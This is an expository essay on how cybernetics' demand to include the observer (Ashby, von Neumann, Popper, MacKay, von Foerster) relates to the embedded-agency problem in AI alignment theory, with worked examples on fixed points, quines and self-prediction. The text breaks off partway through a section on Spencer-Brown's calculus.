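# Observer inclusion in cybernetics and embedded agency in AI alignment theory

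## What it means to include the observer or the agent

Observer inclusion is the demand that a description of a system also account for whoever is describing it. Cyberneticians began to make this demand in the late 1960s. Embedded agency is the problem, in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), of how an agent can learn about the world and choose well when it is part of that world. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, began working on the problem around 2010. Both subjects start from nearly the same idea, that nobody describes the world or acts on it from outside. The historical question of whether the older subject anticipated the newer one is easy to get wrong, because "include the observer" has more than one meaning.

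Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It got its modern name from a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its central idea is circularity. In a thermostat, for example, the switch turns the heater on and off, and the heat from the heater flips the switch. Agent foundations is the branch of AI alignment research that seeks a mathematical theory of reasoning and choice for real, bounded agents, meaning agents with finite memory and finite time to compute.

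### A robot, a room and an engineer

For example, a small wheeled robot and an engineer might be in the same room. The robot measures the distances around it with a laser and uses the readings to map the room and plan a route to its charging dock. The engineer records where the robot goes. The robot's map and the engineer's record are both descriptions made from inside the room.

The engineer first has to decide what the system is, and pointing at the robot is not enough. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that any material object has endlessly many properties (mass, temperature, conductivity, a film of moisture), and nobody studies them all. A system is therefore "a list of variables" that the experimenter has picked. The list is good if the same state always leads to the same next state. Ashby's example is a pendulum 40 centimetres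 long, observed every quarter of a second. If it is released at 30°, it stands at 10° at the next observation and at −24°, on the other side, at the one after. If it is released at 10°, it next stands at 3°. With angle as the only variable, 10° is therefore followed by −24° in one case and 3° in the other. Adding angular velocity to the list removes the contradiction.

The engineer goes through the same steps. When the list contains only position, the robot at the centre of the room turns left on one run and right on another. Adding heading, speed and battery charge removes most of the discrepancies, but the robot still sometimes swerves at the same spot, with everything else equal, when the engineer has moved the chair. To get a consistent record, she has to add the chair, and therefore herself, to the list.

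Including the observer in this sense is easy and creates no paradox. Ashby remarked that an experimenter temporarily couples himself to the system during an experiment. His book defines coupling exactly. Two machines are coupled when the state of each sets the input of the other, and together they form one larger machine. If x is the robot's state and y is the engineer's, the larger machine's state is (x, y).

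But the chair covers the engineer only as an obstacle. It leaves out the person who chose the list and stopped adding to it when the record looked right. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville thought this omission typical of scientific reports. In *Second Order Cybernetics*, Glanville (2003) wrote that experimenters set up their apparatus, adjust it until it behaves in the way they are looking for, and then stop. The published account leaves out the adjusting, as if everything had simply happened.

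Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese-born physicist at the University of Illinois, wanted to include the observer again. In *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1979) characterizes an observer by the ability to make descriptions, and argues that when we ask what properties an observer has, we must "account for our own accounting". On this ground he separated second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems, from first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems. He made his plainest argument later, in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991). Writing a theory of the brain takes a brain, so a theory with any claim to completeness has to account for its own writing, and its writer has to account for herself.

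In alignment theory, the robot is an agent: something that receives information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from. Its world model is the representation it uses to predict and plan, here the map together with a rule for how wheel commands change its position. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out the usual mathematics in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step t, the agent emits an action a<sub>t</sub>, and the environment returns a percept e<sub>t</sub>, which consists of an observation and a reward. Together these form a history a<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub>a<sub>2</sub>e<sub>2</sub>…. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history so far. An environment is a function ν(e<sub>1:t</sub> ‖ a<sub>1:t</sub>) that gives the probability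 of the percepts e<sub>1:t</sub> if the agent takes the actions a<sub>1:t</sub>. For the robot, the actions are wheel commands, the observations are laser readings, and the reward might be one point for each newly mapped square metre.

Ashby had described nearly the same arrangement in an exercise for his readers. He asked whether they agreed that an organism's muscles are the environment's input and its sensory organs are the environment's output.

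The formalism doesn't quite fit the robot, because it lets the room affect the robot only through the percept. In a real room, a hot afternoon can slow the processor, a knock against the table leg can bend the laser mount, and the engineer can install a different program. Alignment theorists call an agent dualistic when their model puts it outside its environment and lets the two interact only through fixed inputs and outputs. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and presses buttons. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the same comparison to contrast a dualistic agent with an embedded one, which is part of the environment it models and acts on and is made of the same material.

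Von Foerster said in 1991 that people who consider themselves apart from the universe see it unfold as if "through a peephole", while those who consider themselves part of it change themselves and the universe whenever they act. The peephole, like the game screen, represents the view of someone separate from the world they observe.

The consequences for the robot are more practical than those for the engineer. Its map has to fit into a memory that is itself in the room. If the memory holds m bits, it can store at most 2<sup>m</sup> different maps. The room contains those m bits and much else, so it can be in far more than 2<sup>m</sup> states, and some different states must share a map. A better laser would not change this. The robot's own next move is also a fact about the world it is planning for. While evaluating a left turn, the robot may be able to work out from its own program that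 it will turn right.

To "include the observer" can mean that the engineer's report should account for the engineer, or that the robot's model should include the robot. Cybernetic usage does not settle which is meant. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Observer*, a glossary entry, lists six senses of the word. One is a person who watches without taking part. Another is an observer who becomes part of the system under study by observing it. A third, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, is any system that can interact with its own states as if with representations. Glanville defined the observer as "The system that determines what is the case", which also covers the robot. The most useful definition counts as an observer whoever or whatever distinguishes a system from its surroundings and describes it. On that definition the engineer and the robot are both observers, so a reader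 of any cybernetic text has to check which of the two its argument is about.

### Referring to oneself without a regress

A description that includes its own maker may also describe itself. This is an example of self-reference, in which a sentence, program or description refers to itself. Self-reference has a bad reputation, and von Foerster cited the sentence usually blamed for it, "I am a liar", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

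Fixed points help to sort the harmless cases from the harmful ones. A fixed point of an operation F is a value that F leaves unchanged, so that x = F(x). Suppose that the robot forecasts where along the five-metre wall it will stop, and that its program uses the forecast in deciding where to stop. Let F(x) be the place, in metres from the left end, where it stops after forecasting x. A forecast is correct exactly when it is a fixed point of F. If F(x) = 1 + x/2, the forecast x = 2 comes true. The robot can find this forecast by starting from 0 and applying F repeatedly, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Suppose instead that the program allows only two forecasts, "left end" and "right end", and always sends the robot to the end it did not forecast. This F has no fixed point, so no forecast can be right. The liar sentence has the same structure, with "true" and "false" in place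 of the two ends.

The other common worry is regress. If the engineer's report must describe the engineer writing the report, it must apparently contain a description of the report, which contains a description of the engineer writing it, and so on without end. Glanville asked whether second-order cybernetics similarly needs a third order to describe it, and then a fourth, and he argued that the higher orders collapse. A detached description of a second-order system is formally third-order, but the act of describing is ordinary first-order description. A description that includes its own observer is formally fourth-order and collapses to the second. This is a reasonable argument for stopping at two standpoints, but it does not produce a finite text that contains a complete description of itself.

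Computer science does produce one. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

It has 41 characters. The first half stores a string of 21 characters under the name s. The second half fills that string in with itself and prints the result. Python replaces the placeholder %r with the whole of s in quotation marks, and replaces the doubled percent sign with a single one. The output is exactly the line above.

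A quine uses its stored string twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as a text to quote. The string contains a placeholder where the copy of itself should go, so the regress never starts. Running a program turns its text into an output, and a quine is a fixed point of this operation because its output equals its text.

The same can be done in other programming languages because of the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For every computable function Q of two arguments, there is a program e that, on input y, outputs Q(e, y). A programmer can therefore write any program as though it already had its own full text, and a program that behaves that way exists. Demski and Garrabrant rely on this when they write an agent and its universe as two short programs that refer to each other.

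The robot could therefore carry its entire source code and reason about it without creating an infinite series of nested copies. However, the source code does not describe the room, so the robot's map is still too small. The robot also cannot tell from the code which of the objects in the laser's view is running it. Finally, even with its own source code, the robot can still build the self-defeating forecast.

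### Four questions about anticipation

Historians of ideas find precursors easily, because almost any statement about observers and worlds resembles some later one. Four questions make the claim that cybernetics anticipated embedded agency specific enough to test.

1. Did the earlier work state the same premise?
2. Did it draw the same problem from that premise?
3. Did it supply a result or technique that solves part of the problem?
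4. Did later authors take it from there?

The answers can differ. Von Foerster's peephole is good evidence about the premise, but the problem he drew from it in 1991 was mainly responsibility. He held that people appeal to objectivity to avoid answering for what they say and do. Someone who builds a mapping robot can accept this and still not know how the robot should plan with a map that leaves out most of the room.

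For this purpose, a result has to be something that a person with the later problem could use. In agent foundations, that mostly means a definition or a proof. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes the work as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon almost entirely through mathematics, and finds it hard to think of an experiment that would bear on it. A reader objects in a reply that only experiments can show whether such mathematics describes any actual agent. The objection is serious, and it also applies to the mathematics of cybernetics, but it concerns how much the results are worth and doesn't settle who had them first.

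Showing that one work influenced another requires evidence of a connection, such as a citation, an acknowledgement, a teacher, or a record that someone read the book. A work can anticipate a later one without any such evidence. For example, Kleene's theorem implied that quines exist about three decades before Hamish Dewar, a lecturer at Edinburgh, wrote the first known one in the 1960s. Kleene anticipated Dewar, but we can't establish from the program alone whether Dewar had read Kleene. Influence also doesn't require a shared purpose. The logician George Spencer-Brown deeply shaped second-order cybernetics with his calculus of distinctions, according to Glanville, but had no interest in the subject.

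Two works can also resemble each other because both drew on a third. When a cybernetician and an alignment researcher treat self-reference in similar ways, the most likely common source is often a logician's work. Von Foerster discussed Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on undecidable propositions at some length, and Demski and Garrabrant build one of their main examples on Löb's theorem of 1955, which grew out of Gödel's work.

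## 1948 to 1960: observers, predictors and self-describing machines in early cybernetics

Von Foerster drew his distinction between observed and observing systems in 1974. Bernard Scott (2004), in *Second-order Cybernetics: An Historical Introduction*, argues that it was latent in the thinking of the early cyberneticians from the start, and reports that von Foerster thought so too. Writings from the first dozen years partly support this. Several people had noticed that observers disturb, select or belong to what they describe, but they did so separately and for different purposes. The neurologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired the conferences at which cybernetics took shape, came closest to second-order cybernetics. According to a later declaration of the American Society for Cybernetics, he understood the subject as an experimental study of how knowledge arises through communication within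 an observer and between observers. His colleagues mostly had narrower concerns.

### Wiener: the observer as an obstacle

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener rejected the hope of some of his friends that the new science would give people the control over society that physics had given them over matter. He argued that the exact sciences have had their great successes where the observer is well isolated from the phenomenon. An astronomer cannot move a star by looking at it. A physicist disturbs individual particles, but usually measures the average effect of enormous numbers of them and can account for the overall disturbance.

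A social scientist has neither advantage. Wiener doubted that any community his anthropologist friends had studied would ever be quite the same afterwards. A missionary who writes down a language may turn his own misunderstandings into its rules. Investigating the stock market is likely to upset it. The people under study also live about as long as the researcher, so the statistical record is short. Wiener concluded that the social sciences would never be precise to more than a very few decimal places, and that scholars would have to leave much of the subject to narrative history.

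In the stock market example, the observer's influence does not by itself rule out a correct prediction. Suppose that a share will stand at 100 next month if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast of x moves the price to 60 + x/2. An analyst who publishes her private estimate of 100 pushes the price to 110 and is wrong, but a forecast of 120 comes true, because 60 + 120/2 = 120. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists under fairly mild conditions, chiefly that the public's reaction varies continuously with the forecast. Wiener's practical complaint still applies, because the analyst has to learn how the price reacts from earlier forecasts, which also moved the market.

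Wiener treated the observer as a source of error in a method. He advised expecting less of the method, and did not propose that a theory of society should include the sociologist.

### Ashby: the observer's list and the regulator's limits

Ashby gave the observer a role that comes before any disturbance. If a system is a list of variables that somebody has picked, then whether it counts as a machine also depends on who picked them. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* defines a determinate machine by its regular behavior, regardless of its material. Ashby conceded that scientists refuse to study lists that give no regularity, such as a pendulum described by its angle alone. He wrote that "it is we who decide" what to accept as machine-like.

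His treatment of the Black Box, a sealed device with some inputs and outputs, makes the dependence more precise. The experimenter sets the inputs, reads the outputs and records both at each moment. Everything she can learn about the box is a re-coding of that record. She cannot determine the wiring from it, because indefinitely many different networks of relays produce the same behaviour.

Two observers can disagree about how many states the same machine has. Ashby describes a machine with five states, a to e. One observer can distinguish all five, while another cannot tell a, b and c apart, or d from e, and so sees only two states. If states that look the same to the second observer always lead to states that also look the same, the two-state machine is perfectly regular, and both observers have described the device correctly. Ashby called the simpler machine a homomorphism of the other.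 Anyone describing the machine's complexity therefore needs to specify what the observer can distinguish.

The same holds for variety, Ashby's measure of how many different states something can be in. His law of requisite variety uses this measure to set a limit on regulation. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* presents the law as a game in which a disturbance D makes a move, a regulator R responds to it, and a table gives the outcome for each pair of moves. The basic version assumes that if R always makes the same reply, different disturbances produce different outcomes. In Ashby's example, D has nine moves and R has three, so R cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3.

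Suppose that the weather warms a water bath by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 8, and that a cooler can remove 0, 3 or 6 degrees. The best rule is to remove nothing after a warming of 0, 1 or 2 degrees, 3 degrees after a warming of 3, 4 or 5, and 6 degrees after a warming of 6, 7 or 8. The water then always ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too warm. No rule can leave fewer than three outcomes, because each setting of the cooler brings at most one disturbance to any given temperature. Three settings can therefore bring at most three disturbances to the same temperature, so nine disturbances must lead to at least three temperatures.

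With varieties measured as logarithms, the law becomes a subtraction:

V<sub>O</sub> ≥ V<sub>D</sub> − V<sub>R</sub>

Here V<sub>O</sub> is the variety of the outcomes. In the example, log<sub>2</sub> 9 − log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is log<sub>2</sub> 3 again.

Ashby stressed that this is a theorem about arrangements in a rectangular table, so no new device can disprove it. A designer can still escape the condition, for example by adding thick insulation. If the insulation gives every three neighbouring disturbances the same effect, three settings may be enough to hold the water at one temperature. The owner can also escape it by buying a less precise thermometer. If she cannot tell 0, 1 and 2 degrees apart, she sees them as one outcome, and the regulation looks perfect to her.

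The law applies to any agent with fewer responses than its world has disturbances, which makes it an early quantitative result about being small in a large world. But it counts the agent's possible actions, and a cooler can reach the limit without representing itself at all. (The theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970 does concern a regulator's model, though of the system it regulates.)

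### Von Neumann: a machine that carries its own description

A counting argument also seemed to rule out a machine that contains its own plan. The mathematician John von Neumann, who exchanged ideas with Wiener, took up this problem in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave at a symposium in September 1948. A machine that builds another machine must apparently contain a complete description of its product and the equipment to carry out that description, so it should be more complicated than anything it makes. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced organisms more complicated than their ancestors.

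Von Neumann quantified the difficulty in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death. There, an automaton is a rectangle of α by β cells in an infinite grid. Its plan is a line of cells that lists the state of every cell in the rectangle, with punctuation between the entries, and takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells. To contain its own plan, a 10-by-10 automaton would have to fit at least 212 cells into its 100.

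His solution was to attach the plan to the machine and leave it out of what the plan describes. The 1948 lecture builds the automaton up from these parts:

1. A constructor, A, reads a description and builds the machine that fits it, out of loose parts floating nearby.
2. A copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it.
3. A controller, C, first makes A build the machine and then makes B copy the description. It puts the copy into the new machine and sets the machine loose.
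4. The three together form a machine D = A + B + C. The designer writes a description of D, called I<sub>D</sub>, and inserts it into D. The result is E.

When E runs, A reads I<sub>D</sub> and builds a new D. This D is complete but has no description in it. B then copies I<sub>D</sub>, and C inserts the copy. The new machine consists of D and I<sub>D</sub>, so it is another E and can repeat the process.

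The regress never begins because I<sub>D</sub> describes D and not E. The offspring gets its description by copying, so no description of the description is necessary. Von Neumann noted that D is already complete when the designer writes I<sub>D</sub>, and that "no vicious circle is involved". E uses the description once as instructions and once as data, much as a quine does with its stored string. Kleene's recursion theorem had established ten years earlier that this was logically possible. Von Neumann himself pointed to Alan Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any computing machine whose description it reads. Von Neumann added a way for a physical object to use the trick to make another object.

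Von Neumann also asked why E should need a description, when the copier might examine the machine and duplicate what it finds. To examine a cell, the copier has to stimulate it and register the response. In a working machine, the stimulus may set off activity elsewhere and change what the copier is meant to record. The cells of a stored description do not change when examined. This is the problem Wiener saw in the stock market, now inside a single machine, and von Neumann avoided it by having the machine read a stored description instead of its own active parts.

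Von Neumann also suspected a deeper obstacle, that copying by self-examination would lead to logical paradoxes. Burks explains the likely reasoning using Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. The suspicion went too far, since in the 1970s the computer scientist Richard Laing designed automata that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

Von Neumann's grid version uses cells that can each be in one of 29 states. He stopped work on it around 1953 without finishing the design, and Burks finished it on paper. In *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento reports the first implementation, which he and R. Nobili made in 1994 after extending the original rules to simplify the design.

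E solves the problem of self-description more completely than anything else in early cybernetics, but only in a very undemanding environment. The surrounding region has to be free of other active machines, which may otherwise collide with the offspring and cause unpredictable malfunctions. E has no model of that region and no goal to pursue in it. Nor does the description predict what E will do. Similarly, Turing's universal machine has a finite and fairly short description, but the logician Kurt Gödel observed, in a letter that Burks printed in the same book, that a complete description of its behaviour might be said to be infinite. There is no general procedure for predicting that behaviour, so a full account would have to list every case.

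### Popper: a predictor inside the world it predicts

The philosopher Karl Popper, who did not belong to the cybernetics circle, wrote about prediction. His *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) grew out of a talk he gave in November 1948, two months after von Neumann's lecture. Popper attacked the old idea that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world and the laws of physics. He replaced that intelligence with a predictor, a calculating machine that is itself a physical object, and argued that no predictor can answer every question about its own future, even if the laws are exact and the machine makes no errors.

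Suppose the machine simulates itself step by step to predict its own state at noon. If each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation cannot reach the noon state before noon. Recording the machine's present state is also a problem, because storing that information changes the state. A second, faster machine that only observes the first has neither problem.

These points alone don't rule out shortcuts. A machine with a timer that will switch it off at 11.55 can correctly predict, without any simulation, that it will be off at noon. The logical part of the argument rules out such shortcuts for at least some questions. Izolda Takács traces Popper's result to Gödel, and a machine with two lamps illustrates the connection. The machine answers questions by lighting a green lamp for "yes" or a red lamp for "no". If someone asks whether the next lamp it lights will be red, answering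 "yes" lights the green lamp and answering "no" lights the red one, so either answer is false, however fast the machine is and however much information it has about its own circuits.

A technician with the circuit diagram may know that the red lamp will light, and her knowledge creates a difficulty for the conclusion Popper wanted. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), he held that nobody can completely predict the growth of knowledge from within the world, and that a theory like Newton's, which looks deterministic, gives no ground for thinking that the world is deterministic. But the lamp machine is fully deterministic, and it still cannot answer whether the lamp will light. Popper could reply that the technician is a predictor too, with a blind spot of her own. That is true, but it means only that no single predictor inside the world can foresee everything.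 Popper's argument does establish this limit, but the limit holds whether or not determinism is true, so it does not show that the future is open.

### MacKay: a forecast of one's own choice

Donald MacKay was a British physicist who had turned to studying the brain. Unlike Popper, he was an insider in cybernetics. He, Ashby and Turing belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club that met to discuss the subject. His 1960 paper in the journal *Mind*, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, moves the problem from a calculating machine to a person making up her mind.

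MacKay granted his opponents that the brain is as mechanical as clockwork. He was comfortable with this assumption, and began *Man as a Mechanism* (1960) by comparing the study of the brain with that of the heart, lungs and kidneys. His argument also needed the premise that what a person believes makes a difference to the state of her brain. Fink's *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* distinguishes an introspective description of someone's mental states from an external description of the states of her nerve cells. MacKay's argument depends on what happens when that person reads the external description.

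Suppose a scientist has recorded the complete state of Ana's brain and calculated what state it will be in when she chooses a drink at four o'clock. If he keeps the forecast to himself, it may be entirely accurate. If he shows it to Ana and she believes it, her brain changes and the forecast no longer describes it. He might then try to calculate the state her brain will be in if she believes the corrected forecast. He may be able to find such a forecast, just as the analyst found the share price of 120, but it is accurate only if Ana believes it. If she rejects it, her brain will be in a different state and she will have been right to reject it. MacKay concluded that no complete forecast has an unconditional claim on her assent. The onlookers can be right to believe a forecast that she would be wrong to believe. Until she decides, she is not mistaken to regard the matter as open.

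MacKay's argument is sound for complete brain states, because believing the forecast and rejecting it are different states of Ana's brain, and one description cannot fit both. But a forecast of her choice is much less detailed, because many different brain states lead her to order tea. The objection to MacKay is that some forecasts of a choice stay true when the chooser believes them. Three versions of Ana, who can order only tea or coffee, show how much this objection weakens his argument.

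| Ana's disposition | Order if she believes no forecast | Order if she believes "tea" | Order if she believes "coffee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | tea | coffee | tea |
| Suggestible | tea | tea | coffee |
| Settled | tea | tea | tea |

The contrary Ana behaves like the robot that always drives to whichever end of the wall it did not forecast. The scientist can predict her order as long as he doesn't tell her his forecast, because any forecast she believes will be wrong.

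MacKay's conclusion holds even for the suggestible Ana, to whom the objection seems to apply because she makes either forecast come true by believing it. If she believes "tea", she orders tea and is right. If she rejects "tea" and expects to have coffee, she orders coffee and is also right. She would therefore not be mistaken to reject either forecast.

The settled Ana is an exception. She orders tea whatever she believes about her order, so she is wrong if she rejects the forecast "tea".

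Fixed points can express the difference. Let F(x) be the drink Ana orders when she believes the forecast x. She can correctly believe x if x is a fixed point of F, meaning that F(x) = x. She is bound to believe x only if F(y) = x also holds for the other forecast y, so that she orders x whichever forecast she believes. MacKay's claim therefore fails for any choice that doesn't depend on the chooser's beliefs about it.

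The settled Ana may have thought carefully about which drink she prefers, and a prediction about her order gives her no reason to prefer the other one. So it doesn't seem that a defender can always reply that she has already made her choice and is not deliberating. The better defence is to limit the claim to complete brain states, and to choices that depend on what the chooser expects to choose. MacKay was still answering critics in *Choice in a Mechanistic Universe* (1971).

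MacKay wanted to show that people can be responsible for their choices even if their brains are machines. He did not ask how Ana should work out which drink to order, given that she is a mechanism and may know it. That question became pressing half a century later, when researchers tried to design agents that prove theorems about their own source code.

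## 1960 to 1980: second-order cybernetics and its mathematics of self-reference

Von Foerster made the observer a subject of study in its own right, whereas Wiener, von Neumann, Popper and MacKay had each come across it while working on something else. After a sabbatical that began in 1957, he founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois with seed money from the sponsors of his earlier work on electron tubes. Ashby joined the laboratory, and the English cybernetician Gordon Pask, who developed some of the first teaching machines, visited regularly.

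### The man in the bowler hat

In May 1959, von Foerster told a Chicago conference on self-organizing systems that such systems do not exist. The talk was published in 1960 and is the first chapter of his collected essays, *Understanding Understanding* (2003). A self-organizing system should become more orderly, so its entropy, a measure of disorder, has to fall. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out for an isolated system. Von Foerster therefore reserved the term for a system that takes energy and order from an environment.

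He then had to show that there is an environment. A solipsist, who believes that only he exists and that he imagines everything else, would deny it. Von Foerster's solipsist is a successful businessman in a bowler hat, whom Pask drew for the talk. The argument against him has five steps:

1. The man insists that he is the only reality and that everything else is in his imagination.
2. He has to admit that he imagines other people, and that they resemble him in many ways.
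3. Because they resemble him, he has to let each of them insist on being the only reality.
4. These people also imagine others, and one of the others may be the man in the bowler hat.
5. He is then the only reality and also a figment of somebody else's imagination, which is a contradiction.

Von Foerster removed the contradiction by postulating that the world is real. He based this on a rule he called the principle of relativity, under which two observers should reject a hypothesis that can hold for each of them separately but not for both at once. For example, people on Earth could put the Earth at the centre of the planetary system, and Venusians could put Venus there. The two planets cannot both be at the centre, so something is wrong with the idea of a central planet.

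A solipsist can resist the third step by replying that the people he imagines are free to call themselves the only reality, but are mistaken, like a character in a dream who claims to be the dreamer. This reply is consistent. Von Foerster himself noted that his principle is not a tautology, and he claimed only that the environment is real in a sense that depends on accepting the principle. The argument therefore shows only that anyone who treats other observers as equals cannot also claim to be the only one. It doesn't explain how an observer should tell which of the things around him are observers.

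The same talk also raises the more practical problem that some systems have no skin, so whoever studies them has to decide where they end. The region in which order is growing may move, change shape or disappear, and von Foerster knew of no instrument that could find it. Besides picking a list of variables, as Ashby's experimenter had, von Foerster's has to draw a boundary.

Von Foerster's *Form Perception, Representation and Symbolization* (1962) discusses how automata interact with "the universe in which they are embedded" and how they communicate its features to one another. His use of "embedded" is weak evidence that he had the later problem of embedded agency in mind, since the word is an ordinary way to say that something has surroundings.

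### The argument of "Cybernetics of Cybernetics"

In his 1979 paper, von Foerster starts from a proposition of the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana: "Anything said is said by an observer." Von Foerster expected some of his listeners to find this trivial. He added that anything said is also said to an observer, so two observers and their language form the nucleus of a society. The rest of the argument needs only Maturana's proposition, which implies that every description has a describer.

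Von Foerster then rejects the rule that the observer's properties must not enter the description of what he observes. He objects that an observer without properties could not describe anything, since describing requires abilities. He concludes that the claim to objectivity is nonsense. He doesn't recommend subjectivity instead, because he holds that the negation of a nonsensical proposition is also nonsensical. He proposes a new question, "What are the properties of an observer?"

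The objection works only if the rule means that the observer must have no properties, which would be absurd. The rule can also mean that competent observers should arrive at the same description despite their different properties. A tall engineer and a short one both need eyes and a tape measure to find the length of a room, but they still agree that it is five metres long. In von Foerster's own example, when Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. The example is persuasive because people disagree about obscenity much more than about length. It is a good reason to ask how much a particular description depends on its author, but it does not show that all descriptions depend on their authors equally.

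The new question is worth asking on either reading, and it leads to self-reference because anyone who lists the properties of observers is also an observer, so the list describes its author too. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had kept such cases out of logic with his theory of types, which sorts statements and objects into levels and lets a statement refer only to lower levels. A theory of the observer has to relax this ban without allowing the liar paradox. Von Foerster said that the "essential conceptual pillars" for such a theory already existed, in a calculus of infinite recursions and a calculus of self-reference.

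Von Foerster also took from Pask a distinction between two ways an observer can enter a system. In a first-order stipulation the observer states the system's purpose, and in a second-order stipulation the observer states his own. Von Foerster drew the paper's ethical conclusion from the second-order stipulation.

### Infinite recursion: objects as fixed points

Von Foerster's reference for the calculus of infinite recursions was *Artificial Intelligence and Machines that Understand*, a 1973 article he wrote with Paul Weston for the *Annual Review of Physical Chemistry*. The citation is an early link between second-order cybernetics and AI research, although von Foerster disliked much of that field's vocabulary. In *Thoughts and Notes on Cognition*, he complained that people romanticize computers when they credit them with "memories" or say that they "solve problems".

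He worked through the mathematics in a talk in Geneva in June 1976, for the eightieth birthday of the psychologist Jean Piaget. The talk begins with a creature whose movements change its sensations and whose sensations change its movements. Let M be the rule that turns a sensation into a movement, and S the rule that turns a movement into the next sensation. One full round turns a sensation s into S(M(s)), or F(s) for short. Repeating the round gives F(F(s)), F(F(F(s))) and so on. If the sequence settles on a value x, another round changes nothing, so x = F(x).

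Von Foerster called such values eigenvalues, from the German *eigen*, "own". The mathematician Louis Kauffman later developed the idea under the name eigenform, describing an object as a fixed point of an observer's repeated operations. When a child plays with a ball, for example, her looking, reaching and grasping settle into a stable pattern. Von Foerster held that what we call an object is a token for such stable behaviour.

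His first example is the operation "divide by two and add one", which is also the rule F(x) = 1 + x/2 that the robot used for its forecast. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2. Von Foerster started from 4 and from 1 and reached 2 both times. Each step halves the distance to 2, so after n steps from 10 the value is 2 + 8/2<sup>n</sup>. In the limit, the result depends only on the operation, not on the starting value.

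This always happens when F is a contraction, which means that some number c below 1 satisfies |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ c|x − y| for all x and y. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on the number line, or on any other complete space, has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly converges to that point from every starting value. Here c is ½. Other operations can behave differently.

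| Operation | Start | Result of repeating it | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve and add one | 10 | 6, 4, 3, 2.5, … | 2 |
| Double and subtract two | 2.1 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.6, … | 2, but nearby values move away from it |
| Subtract from one | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | ½, which only a start at ½ reaches |
| Add one | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | none |
| Drop any minus sign | −3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 0 and every positive number |

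Von Foerster knew that repeating an operation doesn't always lead to a single stable value. His example was F(x) = e<sup>cos x</sup>, which has a fixed point near 1.303. For a smooth operation, a fixed point attracts nearby values if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels them if the slope is steeper. The slope here is about −1.26, so values close to 1.303 move away and end up alternating between about 2.445 and 0.464. Von Foerster called these two numbers stable eigenvalues that imply each other. Strictly, they are fixed points of the operation applied twice.

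He also claimed, incorrectly, that eigenvalues are always discrete, because after a small disturbance the process either returns to the old eigenvalue or moves to another one some distance away. The last operation in the table is a counterexample, since a value disturbed from 3 to 3.1 stays at 3.1. The mistake affects his comparison of eigenvalues with objects, which he based partly on the claim that both are separate and stable.

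Eigenvalues can also be words. Von Foerster asked which number makes "This sentence has … letters" true. The other words have 22 letters, so F(n) is 22 plus the number of letters in the name of n. Starting with "ten" and applying F repeatedly gives 25, 32, and then 31, where it stays. Starting with "twenty-three" gives 33, which is also correct. But if "has" is changed to "is composed of", no number makes the sentence true. The other words now have 31 letters, and starting with "ten" gives 34, then alternates between 41 and 39 forever.

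Von Foerster concluded from this mathematics that objects appear to exist only in a subject's experience of its own coordinated movements and sensations. The formula doesn't require this conclusion, because S, the step from a movement to the next sensation, depends on the environment. Suppose a box stands three metres from the robot's starting point, and the robot is meant to stop one metre short of it. Each move covers half the remaining distance to the two-metre point. From position x the robot goes to x + (2 − x)/2, which is 1 + x/2, or "halve and add one" again. If the engineer moves the box to five metres, the rule becomes 2 + x/2 and the robot settles at 4. The fixed point depends on both the robot's behaviour and the box's position, so someone can accept all of the mathematics and still believe that boxes exist independently of robots.

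Von Foerster used the bowler-hat argument to try to get from private experience to a shared world. He argued that objects become objective when one subject assumes that there is another like himself, who in turn assumes the same. He used the alternating pair 2.445 and 0.464 to model two people whose stable behaviours produce each other.

### Re-entry and Varela's third value

Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist, created the calculus of self-reference and, with Maturana, developed the idea of autopoiesis. An autopoietic system produces the components that produce it, as a living cell does. Glanville recalled in *Francisco Varela a working memory* that the calculus was probably meant to provide a mathematical basis for such systems.

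Varela built on *Laws of Form* (1969), in which Spencer-Brown constructs a calculus from a single sign that marks a distinction. If a pair of round brackets stands for the mark, the calculus has two rules:

-( ) =. Two marks side by side are worth one.
- (( )) = nothing. A mark inside a mark cancels it.

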